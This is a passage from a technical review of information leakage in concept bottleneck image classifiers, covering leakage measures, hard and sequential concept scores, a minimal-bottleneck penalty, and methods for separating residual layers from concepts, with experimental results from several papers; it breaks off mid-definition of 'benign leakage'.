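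In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez described in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* how soft scores can carry such a code. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so these two concepts can't distinguish them. But a jointly trained concept head can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs. The output layer can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores.

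As a made-up example, suppose a head would give both concepts 0.95 if it encoded no extra information. If the head instead gives them 0.96 and 0.94 for cats, and 0.94 and 0.96 for dogs, the concept loss rises by only about 0.0002 bits per picture, while the output layer can gain up to one bit about the species. A linear layer can read this code. The log-odds of 0.96 and 0.94 differ by 0.43, so a weight of 10 on that difference gives the correct animal a probability of about 99%.

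Suppose a user confirms that a dog has fur, and the software raises the log-odds for fur from 2.75 to a 95th-percentile value of 5. The fur score is now far above the tail score, so the model switches its answer to "cat". The model had already predicted fur correctly, so with hard scores the confirmation would have changed nothing.

### Leakage without a reward for it

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that training the concept head without access to the task isn't enough to keep extra information out of its scores. Margeloiu and colleagues had suggested this fix in 2021 because they blamed joint training, the only method in which the species loss reaches the concept head.

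Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with equal numbers of odd and even ones. The task was to say whether a digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and carried no information about the answer. They trained the concept head first, froze it, and trained a second network to predict odd or even from its two scores. The second network should have done no better than 50%, but it got 69% right. That accuracy requires the scores to carry at least 0.11 bits of information about the answer.

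This happens because a soft score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, and the score retains some of that similarity. Both scores correlated strongly with the main direction of variation among the images (−0.72 and −0.67), and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

The form of the score also mattered on a smaller artificial dataset with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts. Accuracy on the task label was 74.5% using the true concepts and 99.3% using the raw features. Unbounded concept scores from a head trained only on concepts reached 95.9%, which means that the head had passed on most of the input. Squashing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy to 89.5%. Because squashing is reversible, it made the information harder to use without removing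 any of it.

Leakage gets worse when a concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent yes-or-no concepts and trained a joint bottleneck to predict whether at least two were true, but gave it only two of the concepts. If those two agree, they determine the answer. If they differ, the answer depends on the third, which is equally likely to be true or false, so a model that knows only the values of the two concepts can't exceed 75% accuracy. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the limit at about 83%, but a network they trained on the true labels of the two concepts got 75%.) The bottleneck exceeded 90% whenever λ was 0.1 or lower. Each of its two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, although the concepts were independent in the data.

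Adding a third, unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not fix this. Across runs, that unit predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and in some runs it also carried the two named concepts. The average may understate how often the unit picked up the missing concept, because an AUROC near 0 means the unit encodes the concept with its sign reversed, which is as informative as an AUROC near 1. The named scores also carried extra information, so the third unit and the bottleneck could both hold the same concept.

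Mahinpei and colleagues also warn that hard concepts can carry more information about the task than people expect. They divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 by random planes with no human meaning and used "which side of the plane" as the concepts. The more planes they added, the better the hard values predicted whether the digit was odd or even, though soft scores always did better. This problem differs slightly from leakage, because the hard values seem to be the concepts' own labels, and if so, they contain nothing beyond those labels. The labels themselves are informative about the task, even when the concepts are meaningless.

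### Two kinds of leakage and their measures

The examples above involve two kinds of extra information. Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i and Ĉᵢ for its score. There is leakage between concepts if

I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ),

so that the score for concept i reveals more about concept j than the true value of concept i does. There is leakage about the task if

I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y).

Comparing with the true labels matters because the concepts themselves are correlated. Birds with black wings often have black backs, so a wing score isn't leaking if it carries only as much information about the back as the true wing label does. If it carries more, the bottleneck stores information about the back's colour in both the back score and the wing score. When a user corrects the back score, some of the old evidence about the back then remains in the wing score, just as it would in a separate residual path.

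Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn these comparisons into scores between 0 and 1. For the task, they use

max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y)),

where H(Y) is the entropy of the label, and average over the concepts. For pairs of concepts, they subtract the normalised information between the true values from the normalised information between the two *predicted* scores, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ). This differs a little from the definition above. If two concept heads both become unsure on blurry photographs, their scores will depend on each other even if neither says anything extra about the other's true concept. They estimate the information from the distances between neighbouring data points, which avoids training a new network for each pair.

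A good leakage measure should predict problems that accuracy misses. Parisini and colleagues compared two jointly trained models with the same λ on an artificial dataset. The first passed on concept probabilities and the second passed on log-odds. The first had 99.3% concept accuracy and 99.0% task accuracy, and the second had 99.5% and 99.1%. After every concept was corrected, the first did as well as a head trained on true concepts, but the second fell 30 points short. Both leakage scores were higher for the second model.

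They then trained many models on three artificial datasets, each in two versions, one with weakly related concepts and one with strongly related ones, and correlated leakage with this shortfall after full correction. For task leakage, the correlations ran from 0.54 to 0.84, so it accounts for between 29% and 71% of the variation in the shortfall. The weakest of the six correlations was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). For leakage between concepts, the correlations ran from 0.48 to 0.86. An older impurity score, computed by training small networks to predict each concept from the others' scores, correlated less strongly with the shortfall than task leakage did on all six datasets. On three of them, it correlated about as strongly as leakage between concepts, or slightly more. These results are useful for choosing among models, but they come only from artificial data, and a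 designer who wants to know whether corrections will work should still try some.

In the same experiments, removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons. Using a linear output layer for a task that isn't linear in the concepts increased it in seven of nine, because the scores then have to supply the combinations of concepts that the layer can't compute. Raising λ reduced leakage but never to zero, and at very high values the models began to fail at the task.

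Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure all the scores together instead of one at a time. Their quantity is

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C),

the information about the label that the scores add once the true concepts are known. They estimate it much as in conditional probing, by comparing the log loss of a classifier that sees only the true concepts with that of one that also sees the scores.

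Measuring the scores together can detect a code like the one for cats and dogs. If a clear photograph raises the scores for both fur and tail and a blurry one lowers both, each score alone may be a poor predictor of the species, but the difference between them is still informative. Measuring one score at a time can miss this, for the same reason that a probe on A xor B cannot predict A better than chance.

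Makonnen and colleagues tested the estimate on artificial data with 30 planted levels of leakage, using 500 to 10,000 examples. The estimate generally fell as they planted less leakage, but its accuracy depended heavily on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, tracked the planted level best, and random forests were erratic. Some estimates were negative, although the true amount of information can't be. This happens when the classifier with more inputs overfits and does worse on new data than the one with fewer.

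On the standard bird data, however, this measure would always be zero, even if the scores encoded the species completely. With all 112 attributes and majority-vote labels, the true attributes determine the species, so H(Y|C) is zero and the scores can't add any information about it. The measure is informative only when the concept set is incomplete or the labels vary within a species. The one-score-at-a-time measure of task leakage doesn't have this problem, since a single attribute never determines the species.

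### Hard scores that depend on each other

The most direct remedy is to round the concept scores to 0 or 1. Makonnen and colleagues credit Margeloiu and colleagues with recommending these hard concepts together with independent training, which loses some accuracy. Havasi and colleagues argue that much of this loss occurs because the usual concept head predicts each attribute separately, not because information is missing.

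Suppose the head assigns probability 0.5 each to black wings and brown wings. If the model draws hard values for the two attributes separately, a quarter of the draws have wings that are both entirely black and entirely brown, and another quarter have wings that are neither. The output layer was not trained on such birds. Soft scores avoid the problem because an output layer can learn what a pair of 0.5s means.

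Havasi and colleagues keep the scores hard but predict them in sequence, so that each depends on the photograph and on the values already drawn:

log p(c|x) = Σₖ log p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁).

Once the model has drawn "black", it gives "brown" a probability near zero. To predict a species, it draws 200 complete sets of attributes and averages the output layer's predictions. If a user says that the wings are brown, the model reweights the same draws by how probable brown wings were given the attributes drawn before. Draws with black wings get almost no weight, so correcting one attribute also corrects those that conflict with it.

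The bird results below use a strict measure of concept accuracy, the share of photographs for which all 112 attributes are right at once.

| Training | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
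| Hard, attributes predicted separately | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, attributes predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 almost never gets every attribute right, yet it names the correct species in 82.1% of photographs. In the experiments by Koh and colleagues, a model with the same λ had an average attribute error of only 3.1%, or about three or four wrong attributes per bird. These findings can both be true if nearly every photograph has a few wrong attributes. We would expect this pattern if the scores were serving a second purpose, though the table can't prove that they are.

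The soft and hard models also differ in training and architecture, which makes them harder to compare. The independent soft model and the ordinary hard model train their concept heads on the same loss, so leakage can't explain why the soft model gets all attributes right 48.1% of the time and the hard model 68.0%. The hard models trained for 150 to 200 passes through the data and the soft ones for 60. The hard models also had a two-layer output network instead of a linear layer. Some of their advantage probably comes from these choices. The gain from 68.0% to 81.4% is better evidence that predicting attributes in sequence helps, since both models are hard, although the second trained for somewhat longer.

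As their concepts were corrected, the sequential and joint soft models quickly got worse, while the independent and hard models improved. The hard model with dependent attributes did best, both on the birds and on a second task, scoring how dangerous hospital patients' vital signs were.

Hard scores can't make up for a missing concept, so Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, which for the bird data consists of 100 extra yes-or-no values without labels. This is a discrete residual path, and later designs use a continuous layer instead. When they trained on only some of the attributes, adding the side channel raised accuracy to that of the leaking soft model. They also trained a small network to predict the side channel's values from the named concepts alone. Averaging over those predicted values gives a classification that uses only the concepts, and comparing it with the full model's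 classification shows how much the model relies on the side channel.

The loss does not prevent the side channel's 100 unlabelled values from repeating the named attributes, and 100 bits would be plenty to encode the species. But during training the output layer receives the *true* attributes alongside the side channel, so a copy would have no errors to correct and would not help. The effect of correcting attributes is consistent with this. Corrections helped the bird models with a side channel nearly as much as they helped a model trained on all the attributes, and visibly less only when training had included one or two groups of attributes. If the output layer had relied on a second copy of the species, corrections would have had little effect. Havasi and colleagues did not measure how much the side channel and the attributes overlap, so the side channel could still contain a copy that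 the output layer ignores.

The hard model with dependent attributes needs much more computation to train than a soft one. According to the reported timings, a soft bird model took about 53 minutes on one graphics processor, and the hard model took about 4.6 hours. The side channel added only about 15 minutes.

### A penalty on everything but the concept

The *Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model* by Almudévar and colleagues keeps continuous scores and tries to empty them of everything except the concept. Let Zⱼ be the number that represents concept j. An ordinary bottleneck requires that Zⱼ reveal Cⱼ. The minimal version also penalises

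I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ),

which is whatever Zⱼ says about the photograph beyond the true concept. If this is zero, all photographs with black wings produce the same distribution of wing scores, and the score can't distinguish a crow from a blackbird.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large network, so Almudévar and colleagues derive a loss that bounds it. The steps are short.

1. Make the score noisy. The network outputs a number fⱼ(x), and Zⱼ is that number plus random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

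2. Rewrite the information as a distance. Given the photograph, the label has no further influence on Zⱼ. The conditional mutual information is therefore the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between p(zⱼ|x) and p(zⱼ|cⱼ): the score's distribution for this photograph and its distribution over all photographs with the same label.

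3. Replace the unknown distribution. Computing p(zⱼ|cⱼ) would require averaging over every photograph with that label. Put a simpler distribution q(zⱼ|cⱼ) in its place. The average divergence can only grow, by exactly the divergence of p(zⱼ|cⱼ) from q(zⱼ|cⱼ), so the new expression is an upper bound. Pushing it down also pushes down the information.

4. Choose a convenient q. Almudévar and colleagues use a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on mⱼ = 3 if the concept is present and mⱼ = −3 if it is absent. The divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared distance between their centres.

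The penalty is therefore ½(fⱼ(x) − mⱼ)², and the whole loss for one photograph is

−log q(y|z) − β Σⱼ log q(cⱼ|zⱼ) + γ Σⱼ ½(fⱼ(x) − mⱼ)².

The first term rewards predicting the species, the second rewards predicting the concepts, and γ sets the strength of the bottleneck. The obvious value for a correction is now either 3 or −3, so the percentile rule is unnecessary.

The derived penalty is the familiar squared error on the concept labels. The ordinary concept loss barely distinguishes between large scores, which leaves a wide range in which the network can encode extra information. Raising the log-odds of a present attribute from 5 to 7 changes that loss by less than 0.01 bits, but raises the squared penalty from 2 to 8. Small deviations from the target add little to the squared penalty, but the noise obscures them. If the network shifts a score by 0.1 up or down to signal something, the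 noisy score carries at most 0.007 bits of that signal.

Almudévar and colleagues tested the method by leaving some properties out of the concept set. They then measured what share of the uncertainty about those properties the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts already removed. On two collections of computer-generated objects, the scores from ordinary bottlenecks removed 28.1% and 18.1%. With the strongest penalty, both figures fell to 0.0%. Ordinary scores even revealed properties irrelevant to the task, such as an object's orientation, and the penalty stopped this at every strength tested.

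The evidence is much weaker for the birds. With 12 groups of attributes as concepts and 15 groups withheld, the share was 3.8 ± 0.8% for the ordinary bottleneck and 2.4 ± 1.0% with the strongest penalty, so the error bars overlap. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the share fell from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that the backbone's capacity limits removal on varied data. The form of the penalty may be another reason. If an attribute is present with probability p given the photograph, the output that minimises the squared penalty is 3(2p − 1). A hidden wing gives a score near 0 and a clear black wing a score near 3. The score therefore still depends on how sure the network is, and the digit experiment showed how much a network's confidence can reveal. The results fit this explanation, since removal was complete on the two datasets where the models predicted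 every concept perfectly and weakest on CIFAR-10, where concept accuracy was about 85%.

Removing useful information lowers accuracy. On the two generated datasets, task accuracy fell from about 100% to 24.9% and 30.1%, because the remaining concepts contained little information about the answer. On the birds, it fell from 77.6% to 73.5% with the strongest penalty, but was 78.3% with a mild one. A model with hard, dependent attributes scored 75.5% in the same comparison, so on birds the strictest continuous bottleneck had no clear advantage in accuracy over rounding. The continuous bottleneck's mild and medium versions responded best to corrections. Almudévar and colleagues regard the lost accuracy as a sign that the method works, since the model had been using properties that weren't among its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage as useful when concepts are missing.

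### What discrete scores cost with discovered concepts

Hard scores can lower a model's accuracy, but a model can also make up for the information missing from each score by using more of them. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) measure this increase in bottlenecks that need no attribute labels. They use a sparse autoencoder to find a pool of 8,192 features in a frozen image network, and train an ordinary classifier, the teacher, on the same network. The method then adds features to the bottleneck one at a time, choosing those that best explain its remaining disagreements with the teacher. It stops when the bottleneck's accuracy is close enough to the teacher's or no longer improves. Each feature's score can be continuous or record only whether the feature is present.

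The table gives the average number of concepts selected over three runs, and the accuracy relative to the teacher in percentage points.

| Images | Concepts, discrete | Concepts, continuous | Accuracy gap, discrete | Accuracy gap, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten easily told classes | 90 | 34 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Ten dog breeds | 89 | 37 | +0.3 | −1.8 |
| Fifteen machines | 141 | 110 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
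| Twenty animals and machines | 79 | 76 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| 102 flowers | 335 | 166 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| Seven skin conditions | 465 | 447 | −4.6 | −2.2 |

Discrete scores needed more concepts on all six datasets, and at least twice as many on three. On the other three, the difference was within the variation between runs. Accuracy was also lower with discrete scores on every dataset except the dog breeds. Reading a bottleneck with 90 concepts instead of 34 is a burden, even if each concept is easier to interpret.

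Stammer and colleagues use continuous scores by default and note that discrete ones can reduce leakage further, but they don't measure by how much. The measures above compare a score with the true value of its concept, so they can't be applied to features that an autoencoder discovers, which have no true values. Some of the extra concepts in the discrete models may explicitly represent information that the continuous scores carried in their exact values, but the counts alone can't establish that.

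## Separating a residual layer from the concepts in image classifiers

Neither rounding the scores nor penalising their extra information can supply a concept missing from the list, so many designers add unlabelled units alongside the concept scores. In 2023, Zabounidis and colleagues compared three methods for keeping information about the named concepts out of those units and tested whether the output layer then relied on the concepts.

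### The hybrid and the hybrid post-hoc model

The *hybrid* model widens the bottleneck. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines its layer as k concept scores plus m unlabelled units. Joint training uses the same loss as an ordinary bottleneck, with the concept loss applied only to the k scores. The other m units are trained only on the species loss, and any feature that helps identify the species lowers that loss, including wing colour. Havasi and colleagues' 100 unlabelled bits are a discrete version of this design. Sawada and Nakamura's *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) adds another route, in which the network also computes a weight for every concept from each image. According to *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), the extra units in hybrids compensate for missing concepts but make the model less interpretable and less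 responsive to corrections.

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) build their *hybrid post-hoc* model in four steps, starting from a trained network and without needing concept labels for its training images.

1. For each concept, take 50 images that show it and 50 that don't, run the backbone on them, and fit a flat boundary between the two groups of hidden states. Keep the vector cᵢ perpendicular to the boundary.
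2. Score a new image by how far its hidden state H extends along that vector: ⟨H, cᵢ⟩ / ‖cᵢ‖².
3. Train a linear predictor g from the scores to the classes, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
4. Freeze the concept vectors and g. Then fit a linear residual predictor r on the whole hidden state by minimising the loss of g(scores) + r(H).

On CIFAR-100, the original classifier was right 70.1% of the time, the concept-based predictor 52.0%, and the sum of the two predictors 68.0%. On the bird images, the accuracies were 61.2%, 58.8% and 61.0%.

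### Why fitting the residual second doesn't separate it

The residual layer r can change the weight of any concept, because it takes the whole hidden state H as input and the concept scores are weighted sums of H. This makes g + r a single linear classifier on H. So r is not limited to learning what the concepts leave over, although the order of training suggests that it would be, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues hypothesised that it would compensate for gaps in the concept set.

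Suppose every training photograph of a table also shows a dog. The best classifier for those photographs might give "dog" a weight of 3 as evidence for "table", while the penalty on g keeps the weight in g at 1. Then r can lower the loss by supplying the other 2. A user who deletes "dog" from g removes only a third of the concept's influence.

With ordinary least squares and no penalty, the errors left by g would be uncorrelated with every concept score, and so would the output of an r fitted to those errors. This guarantee doesn't apply to the hybrid post-hoc model, which uses a classification loss and a penalised g. Even if it did, the output of r could be uncorrelated with the concept scores without being independent of them.

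Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran ten experiments much like the one with dogs and tables. They set the weight of the misleading concept to zero and scaled up the remaining weights to compensate. This raised accuracy by 9.3 points in the concept-only model and by 5.8 points in the hybrid. They suspect the hybrid gained less because r still held some of the deleted concept. In a second study, 30 people chose which concepts to delete, and the gains were much closer, at 9.9 points for the concept-only model and 9.4 for the hybrid.

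They also found that r changed the predicted class mostly when g was unsure and likely to be wrong. This is reassuring about r's effect on the answers, but it is little evidence of what r contains. An r that merely repeated the concepts would agree with g and leave the answer unchanged.

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports a separate test of the same design, on datasets where the concept-only version had responded poorly to corrections. Adding r improved predictions slightly but had no significant effect on how quickly accuracy rose as concepts were corrected. This follows because r is added and stays fixed during a correction, so correcting a concept changes the log-odds by exactly as much as it would without r.

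### Three methods of separation

The classifier in the benchmark by Zabounidis and colleagues has a concept layer and a residual layer, R, side by side on top of a pretrained image network. During training, the output layer receives the *true* concepts together with R, and the species loss changes R but not the concept scores. This method, which they call *semi-independent training*, does not push the scores to encode extra information about the species, so the comparison can focus on R.

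*Iterative normalisation* changes the layers themselves. It joins the concept scores and residual units of each image into one vector x and computes

x′ = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ (x − μ),

where μ is the average vector in the batch, and D and Λ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The formula centres the data, rotates them onto uncorrelated directions, scales every direction to a variance of 1 and rotates back. Afterwards no two units are correlated.

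The algorithm approximates this result in T steps. Zabounidis and colleagues give T = 2 as an example, because too many steps can disturb training. With the standard update rule, two steps reduce a correlation of 0.8 between two units of equal variance to about 0.42, so considerable overlap can remain. The method also removes harmless correlations among the concepts, such as the one between black wings and black backs.

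The *cross-correlation penalty* adds a term to the loss instead. For a batch of b images, let C be the matrix of concept values and R the matrix of residual values. Then

M = CᵀR / b, and the penalty is the sum of Mᵢⱼ² over all i ≠ j.

Each entry of M pairs one concept with one residual unit. Leaving out i = j makes sense when a layer is compared with itself, since the diagonal then holds the variances. Here it exempts concept 1 paired with unit 1, concept 2 paired with unit 2, and so on. If the code follows the published formula, a residual unit can copy the concept with the same number for free. As with HSIC, a network can also lower the penalty just by shrinking R, and the output layer can compensate with larger weights. (The language model Steerling-8B, covered later, uses a related covariance penalty.)

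The last method minimises an estimate of mutual information called CLUB, short for *contrastive log-ratio upper bound*. An auxiliary network learns q(r|c), the probability of a residual r given the concepts c. The estimate is

the average of log q(r|c) over real pairs, minus its average over mismatched pairs,

where a mismatched pair combines the residual of one image with the concepts of another. If the concepts help to predict the residual, real pairs get higher probabilities and the difference is positive. The auxiliary network learns to predict R from the concepts, while the classifier learns an R that makes this difference small.

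When q is exact, the estimate is never below the true mutual information, but it can be far above it. For example, if R is one bit that agrees nine times in ten with a wing label that is present in half the images, the true value is 0.53 bits and the estimate is 1.27 bits. The estimate can also be too low if q is poor. If q ignores the concepts, both averages are equal, so the estimate is zero whatever R contains.

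The methods also differ in which kinds of dependence they can detect. Suppose a residual unit is 0 for birds without black wings, and +1 or −1 with equal probability for birds with them. Its average is 0 in both groups, so it is uncorrelated with wing colour and neither correlation-based method detects the dependence, even though the unit's absolute value shows whether the wings are black. Or suppose that black wings and black backs each occur in half of the birds, independently of each other, and a unit is 1 when a bird has exactly one of them and 0 otherwise. This unit is uncorrelated with either attribute, although the two together determine it. CLUB can detect both cases if q is flexible enough, because q uses all the concepts at once and can model more than averages.

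None of the three methods can detect the earlier problem with A xor B, because that residual really is independent of the named concept.

### What happened when the concepts or the residual were replaced

Zabounidis and colleagues doubted that any measure of dependence would be enough, so they also replaced parts of the output layer's input. They supplied the true concepts, then the concepts predicted for a different random image, and finally a random residual. If the concepts are complete and the model relies on them, the wrong concepts should reduce accuracy to chance, and the random residual should not reduce it.

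The four datasets were CIFAR-100 with superclasses as concepts, the birds with majority-vote attributes, the birds with the original attribute labels for each photograph, and 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical findings. Accuracies are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Input to the output layer | No residual | Residual, no separation | Cross-correlation | Normalisation | Mutual information |
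|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Unchanged | 11 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| | True concepts | 20 | 72 | 73 | 68 | 83 |
| | Another image's concepts | 1 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 8 |
| | Random residual | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Birds, majority vote | Unchanged | 75 | 79 | 79 | 79 | 76 |
| | True concepts | 99 | 93 | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| | Another image's concepts | 2 | 75 | 61 | 60 | 19 |
| | Random residual | – | 4 | 16 | 22 | 44 |
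| Birds, original labels | Unchanged | 47 | 76 | 76 | 77 | 73 |
| | True concepts | 37 | 77 | 77 | 79 | 75 |
| | Another image's concepts | 2 | 74 | 72 | 74 | 54 |
| | Random residual | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Knee X-rays | Unchanged | 69 | 72 | 72 | 71 | 67 |
| | True concepts | 96 | 78 | 82 | 90 | 94 |
| | Another image's concepts | 39 | 67 | 56 | 38 | 40 |
| | Random residual | – | 46 | 57 | 56 | 66 |

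On the majority-vote birds, the true attributes already determine the species, so a copy of that information in R could add nothing during training. The unseparated model still learned to predict the species almost entirely from R. It was right 75% of the time when given another bird's attributes, but only 4% of the time when given a random residual.

The same model improved from 79% to 93% when it received the true attributes, which by itself would suggest that it relied on them. A likely explanation is that R's predictions are confident for the birds it gets right and close to tied for many of the others. Even a small weight on the attributes could then settle the close cases, while wrong attributes would rarely change the confident ones. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that corrections alone can't show that a model is free of duplication. Normalisation and the mutual-information penalty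 both reached 96% with true attributes, but with another bird's attributes they scored 60% and 19% respectively.

On the X-rays, normalisation dropped from 71% to 56% with a random residual, while the mutual-information penalty dropped only from 67% to 66%. With another patient's findings, both methods fell to about the level of the plain bottleneck, 39%.

CIFAR-100 gave the clearest result. If R contained only a class's position within its superclass, accuracy with random superclasses could not be much above 5%, because a random superclass is right about one time in 20. In this test, the mutual-information model scored 8% and the other three residual models scored 59%. With a random residual, the mutual-information model scored 11%, the same as the bottleneck without a residual. It also gained the most accuracy when given the true superclasses, and it lost no ordinary accuracy.

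On the other datasets, the penalty lowered accuracy compared with the unseparated model, by 3 points on each version of the bird data and 5 on the X-rays. The X-ray model ended up 2 points below the plain bottleneck, so its residual layer brought no benefit in ordinary use. It makes sense that the penalty did less harm on CIFAR-100, where a position within a superclass is independent of the superclass, so the penalty can remove the duplicate information and leave the useful part. Bird attributes depend on the species, so removing them from R also removes information about the species.

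Separation can also backfire when concept labels are noisy, as the original bird labels are for individual photographs. The mutual-information penalty made the model depend more on these unreliable concepts. Replacing the bottleneck's predictions with these labels lowered the model's accuracy from 47% to 37%, probably because the predictions were closer to what is typical of the species.

### Residual size and the measures of dependence

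Zabounidis and colleagues trained models with residual layers of 1 to 64 units. On CIFAR-100, accuracy when given the true concepts peaked at about two units and then declined for the unseparated model and the model with a cross-correlation penalty. It kept rising with the mutual-information penalty. When the concepts were complete, a larger residual layer steadily reduced the benefit of correcting concepts in those first two models, while the other two methods largely prevented this.

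They also checked whether measured dependence predicts accuracy with true concepts. For layers of 8 units or more, the mutual-information estimate (CLUB) explained between 54% and 88% of the variation in this accuracy on CIFAR-100 and the X-rays, while cross-correlation explained at most 29%. The two measures did about equally well on the majority-vote birds, and neither was reliable with one or two units. One of the methods minimises CLUB directly, so a single method with a low estimate and high accuracy could produce much of the correlation.

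### Later tests

In a later journal article, *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, the same group (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2026) adds two datasets, including the CelebA faces, and reports that penalising mutual information restores reliance on the concepts "without sacrificing predictive performance". The 2023 figures for the birds and X-rays support a less favourable conclusion.

Debot and Marra independently tested the problem, but not the three remedies. They replaced the residual with a value that doesn't depend on the image and measured how often the predicted class stayed the same, a share they call the *Sidechannel Independence Score*. Several published designs scored low when trained only for accuracy, which agrees with the benchmark's finding about unseparated models.

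Their remedy penalizes the difference between the predictions made with and without R, and doesn't restrict what R contains. In a model with a linear output layer that judged whether a celebrity looks young, the penalty moved most of the weight from R to the concepts, and accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75%. They argue that making R independent of the concepts would ruin some designs. For example, if R selects which logical rule to apply and the concepts contain everything relevant, an independent R could only select rules at random.

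### Rounding the scores of hybrid models

A hybrid that can use its residual layer may not need to encode extra information in the exact values of its concept scores. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) reports a relevant experiment. Its hybrids were designed to be accurate with few training images, not to be interpretable. Two of the three designs have a connection that skips the bottleneck and joins the concept scores just before the output layer. The third predicts the concepts one after another through the network and passes them on together with the last hidden layer.

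Rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 on the bird data made the plain bottleneck substantially less accurate but barely changed the hybrids' accuracy.

Another of their experiments shows how much the plain model depended on the exact concept scores. They altered photographs imperceptibly so that the predicted species changed but every rounded concept stayed the same. This worked for 57.4% of the test birds that the model had classified correctly, compared with 16.2% for a standard attack that ignores the concepts. The plain model has no residual path, so the changed predictions must have come from the part of the scores that rounding removes.

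The hybrids evidently didn't need the information lost in rounding. The residual layer, R, may encode the same attributes as the scores. Or R may hold only complementary information, and the rounded scores may be good enough for the rest. Rounding alone can't show which is true, because it changes the precision of the scores and leaves R untouched.

For these birds, however, no property was missing from the concept set, since a simple classifier given the true attributes was right every time. The models predicted those attributes poorly. In all of them, about half the photographs had 15 or more of the 112 attributes wrong. If R made up for these errors, it supplied information about the species beyond what the rounded scores gave. That information is also about the attributes, because species and attributes determine each other in this dataset. In the earlier notation, I(R;C|Ĉ) equals I(R;Y|Ĉ),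 and both are then above zero. R was therefore "complementary" in the narrow sense that it corrected the head's mistakes about named concepts, and it may also have repeated the attributes that the head got right.

In the artificial images, R had more legitimate information to add, because the class was a pair of shapes, such as a triangle and a hexagon, while the concepts were properties such as colour and stripes. When the concepts were unrelated to the class, the hybrids did no worse than an ordinary network, so they can work without a useful bottleneck.

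Opsahl and Antun did not swap the concepts or the residual in their rounded hybrids, which would have shown how much each mattered. Debot and Marra came closer to showing this in the digit-addition task described earlier. They rounded every concept prediction before it reached the output layer, and the models still relied heavily on the side channel.

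## Training on corrected concepts instead of separating the paths

The separation methods above limit what the residual path R contains. Another approach leaves R alone and trains the output layer to respond when someone corrects a concept. In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argued for this approach in a position paper, on the grounds that extra information is often necessary and need not interfere with corrections. In October, Marcou and colleagues proposed a model whose residual path changes along with the corrected concepts.

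### What an incomplete concept set costs

The argument starts from I(Y;X|C), the information about the species that the photograph contains and the named attributes lack. A model given only the attributes can't use it. Espinosa Zarlenga counts both a residual path and extra information in the scores as leakage. By this definition, a model with an incomplete concept set and no leakage cannot be accurate. Generating the concept list with a language or vision model doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting bottlenecks still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

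The logic is sound, but missing attributes explain only part of the lost accuracy on the bird data. The 22 attributes in the reduced data come from seven groups, such as bill shape and breast colour. Marcou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the true values of these 22, and it identified the right species 84.9% of the time. A strict bottleneck with hard scores was right 47.9% of the time. So missing attributes account for about 15 points of the loss, and the concept head's mistakes account for about 37.

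A residual path can therefore help by supplying wing colour, which is missing from the reduced concept list, or a better guess about bill shape, which is already on it.

Missing concepts matter more in AwA2, a collection of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes. With nine of those attributes, accuracy was 76.2% using the true values and 68.2% using a strict bottleneck, so the head's mistakes lowered accuracy by only 8 points.

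### Benign leakage

*Benign leakage* is extra information that makes a model accurate without spoiling corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga's definition splits the representation of each concept i into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction overwrites and a remainder Rᵢ that it leaves unchanged. In a hybrid model, C̄ᵢ is the named score, and all the concepts share the unnamed units as their remainder. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions.

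Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

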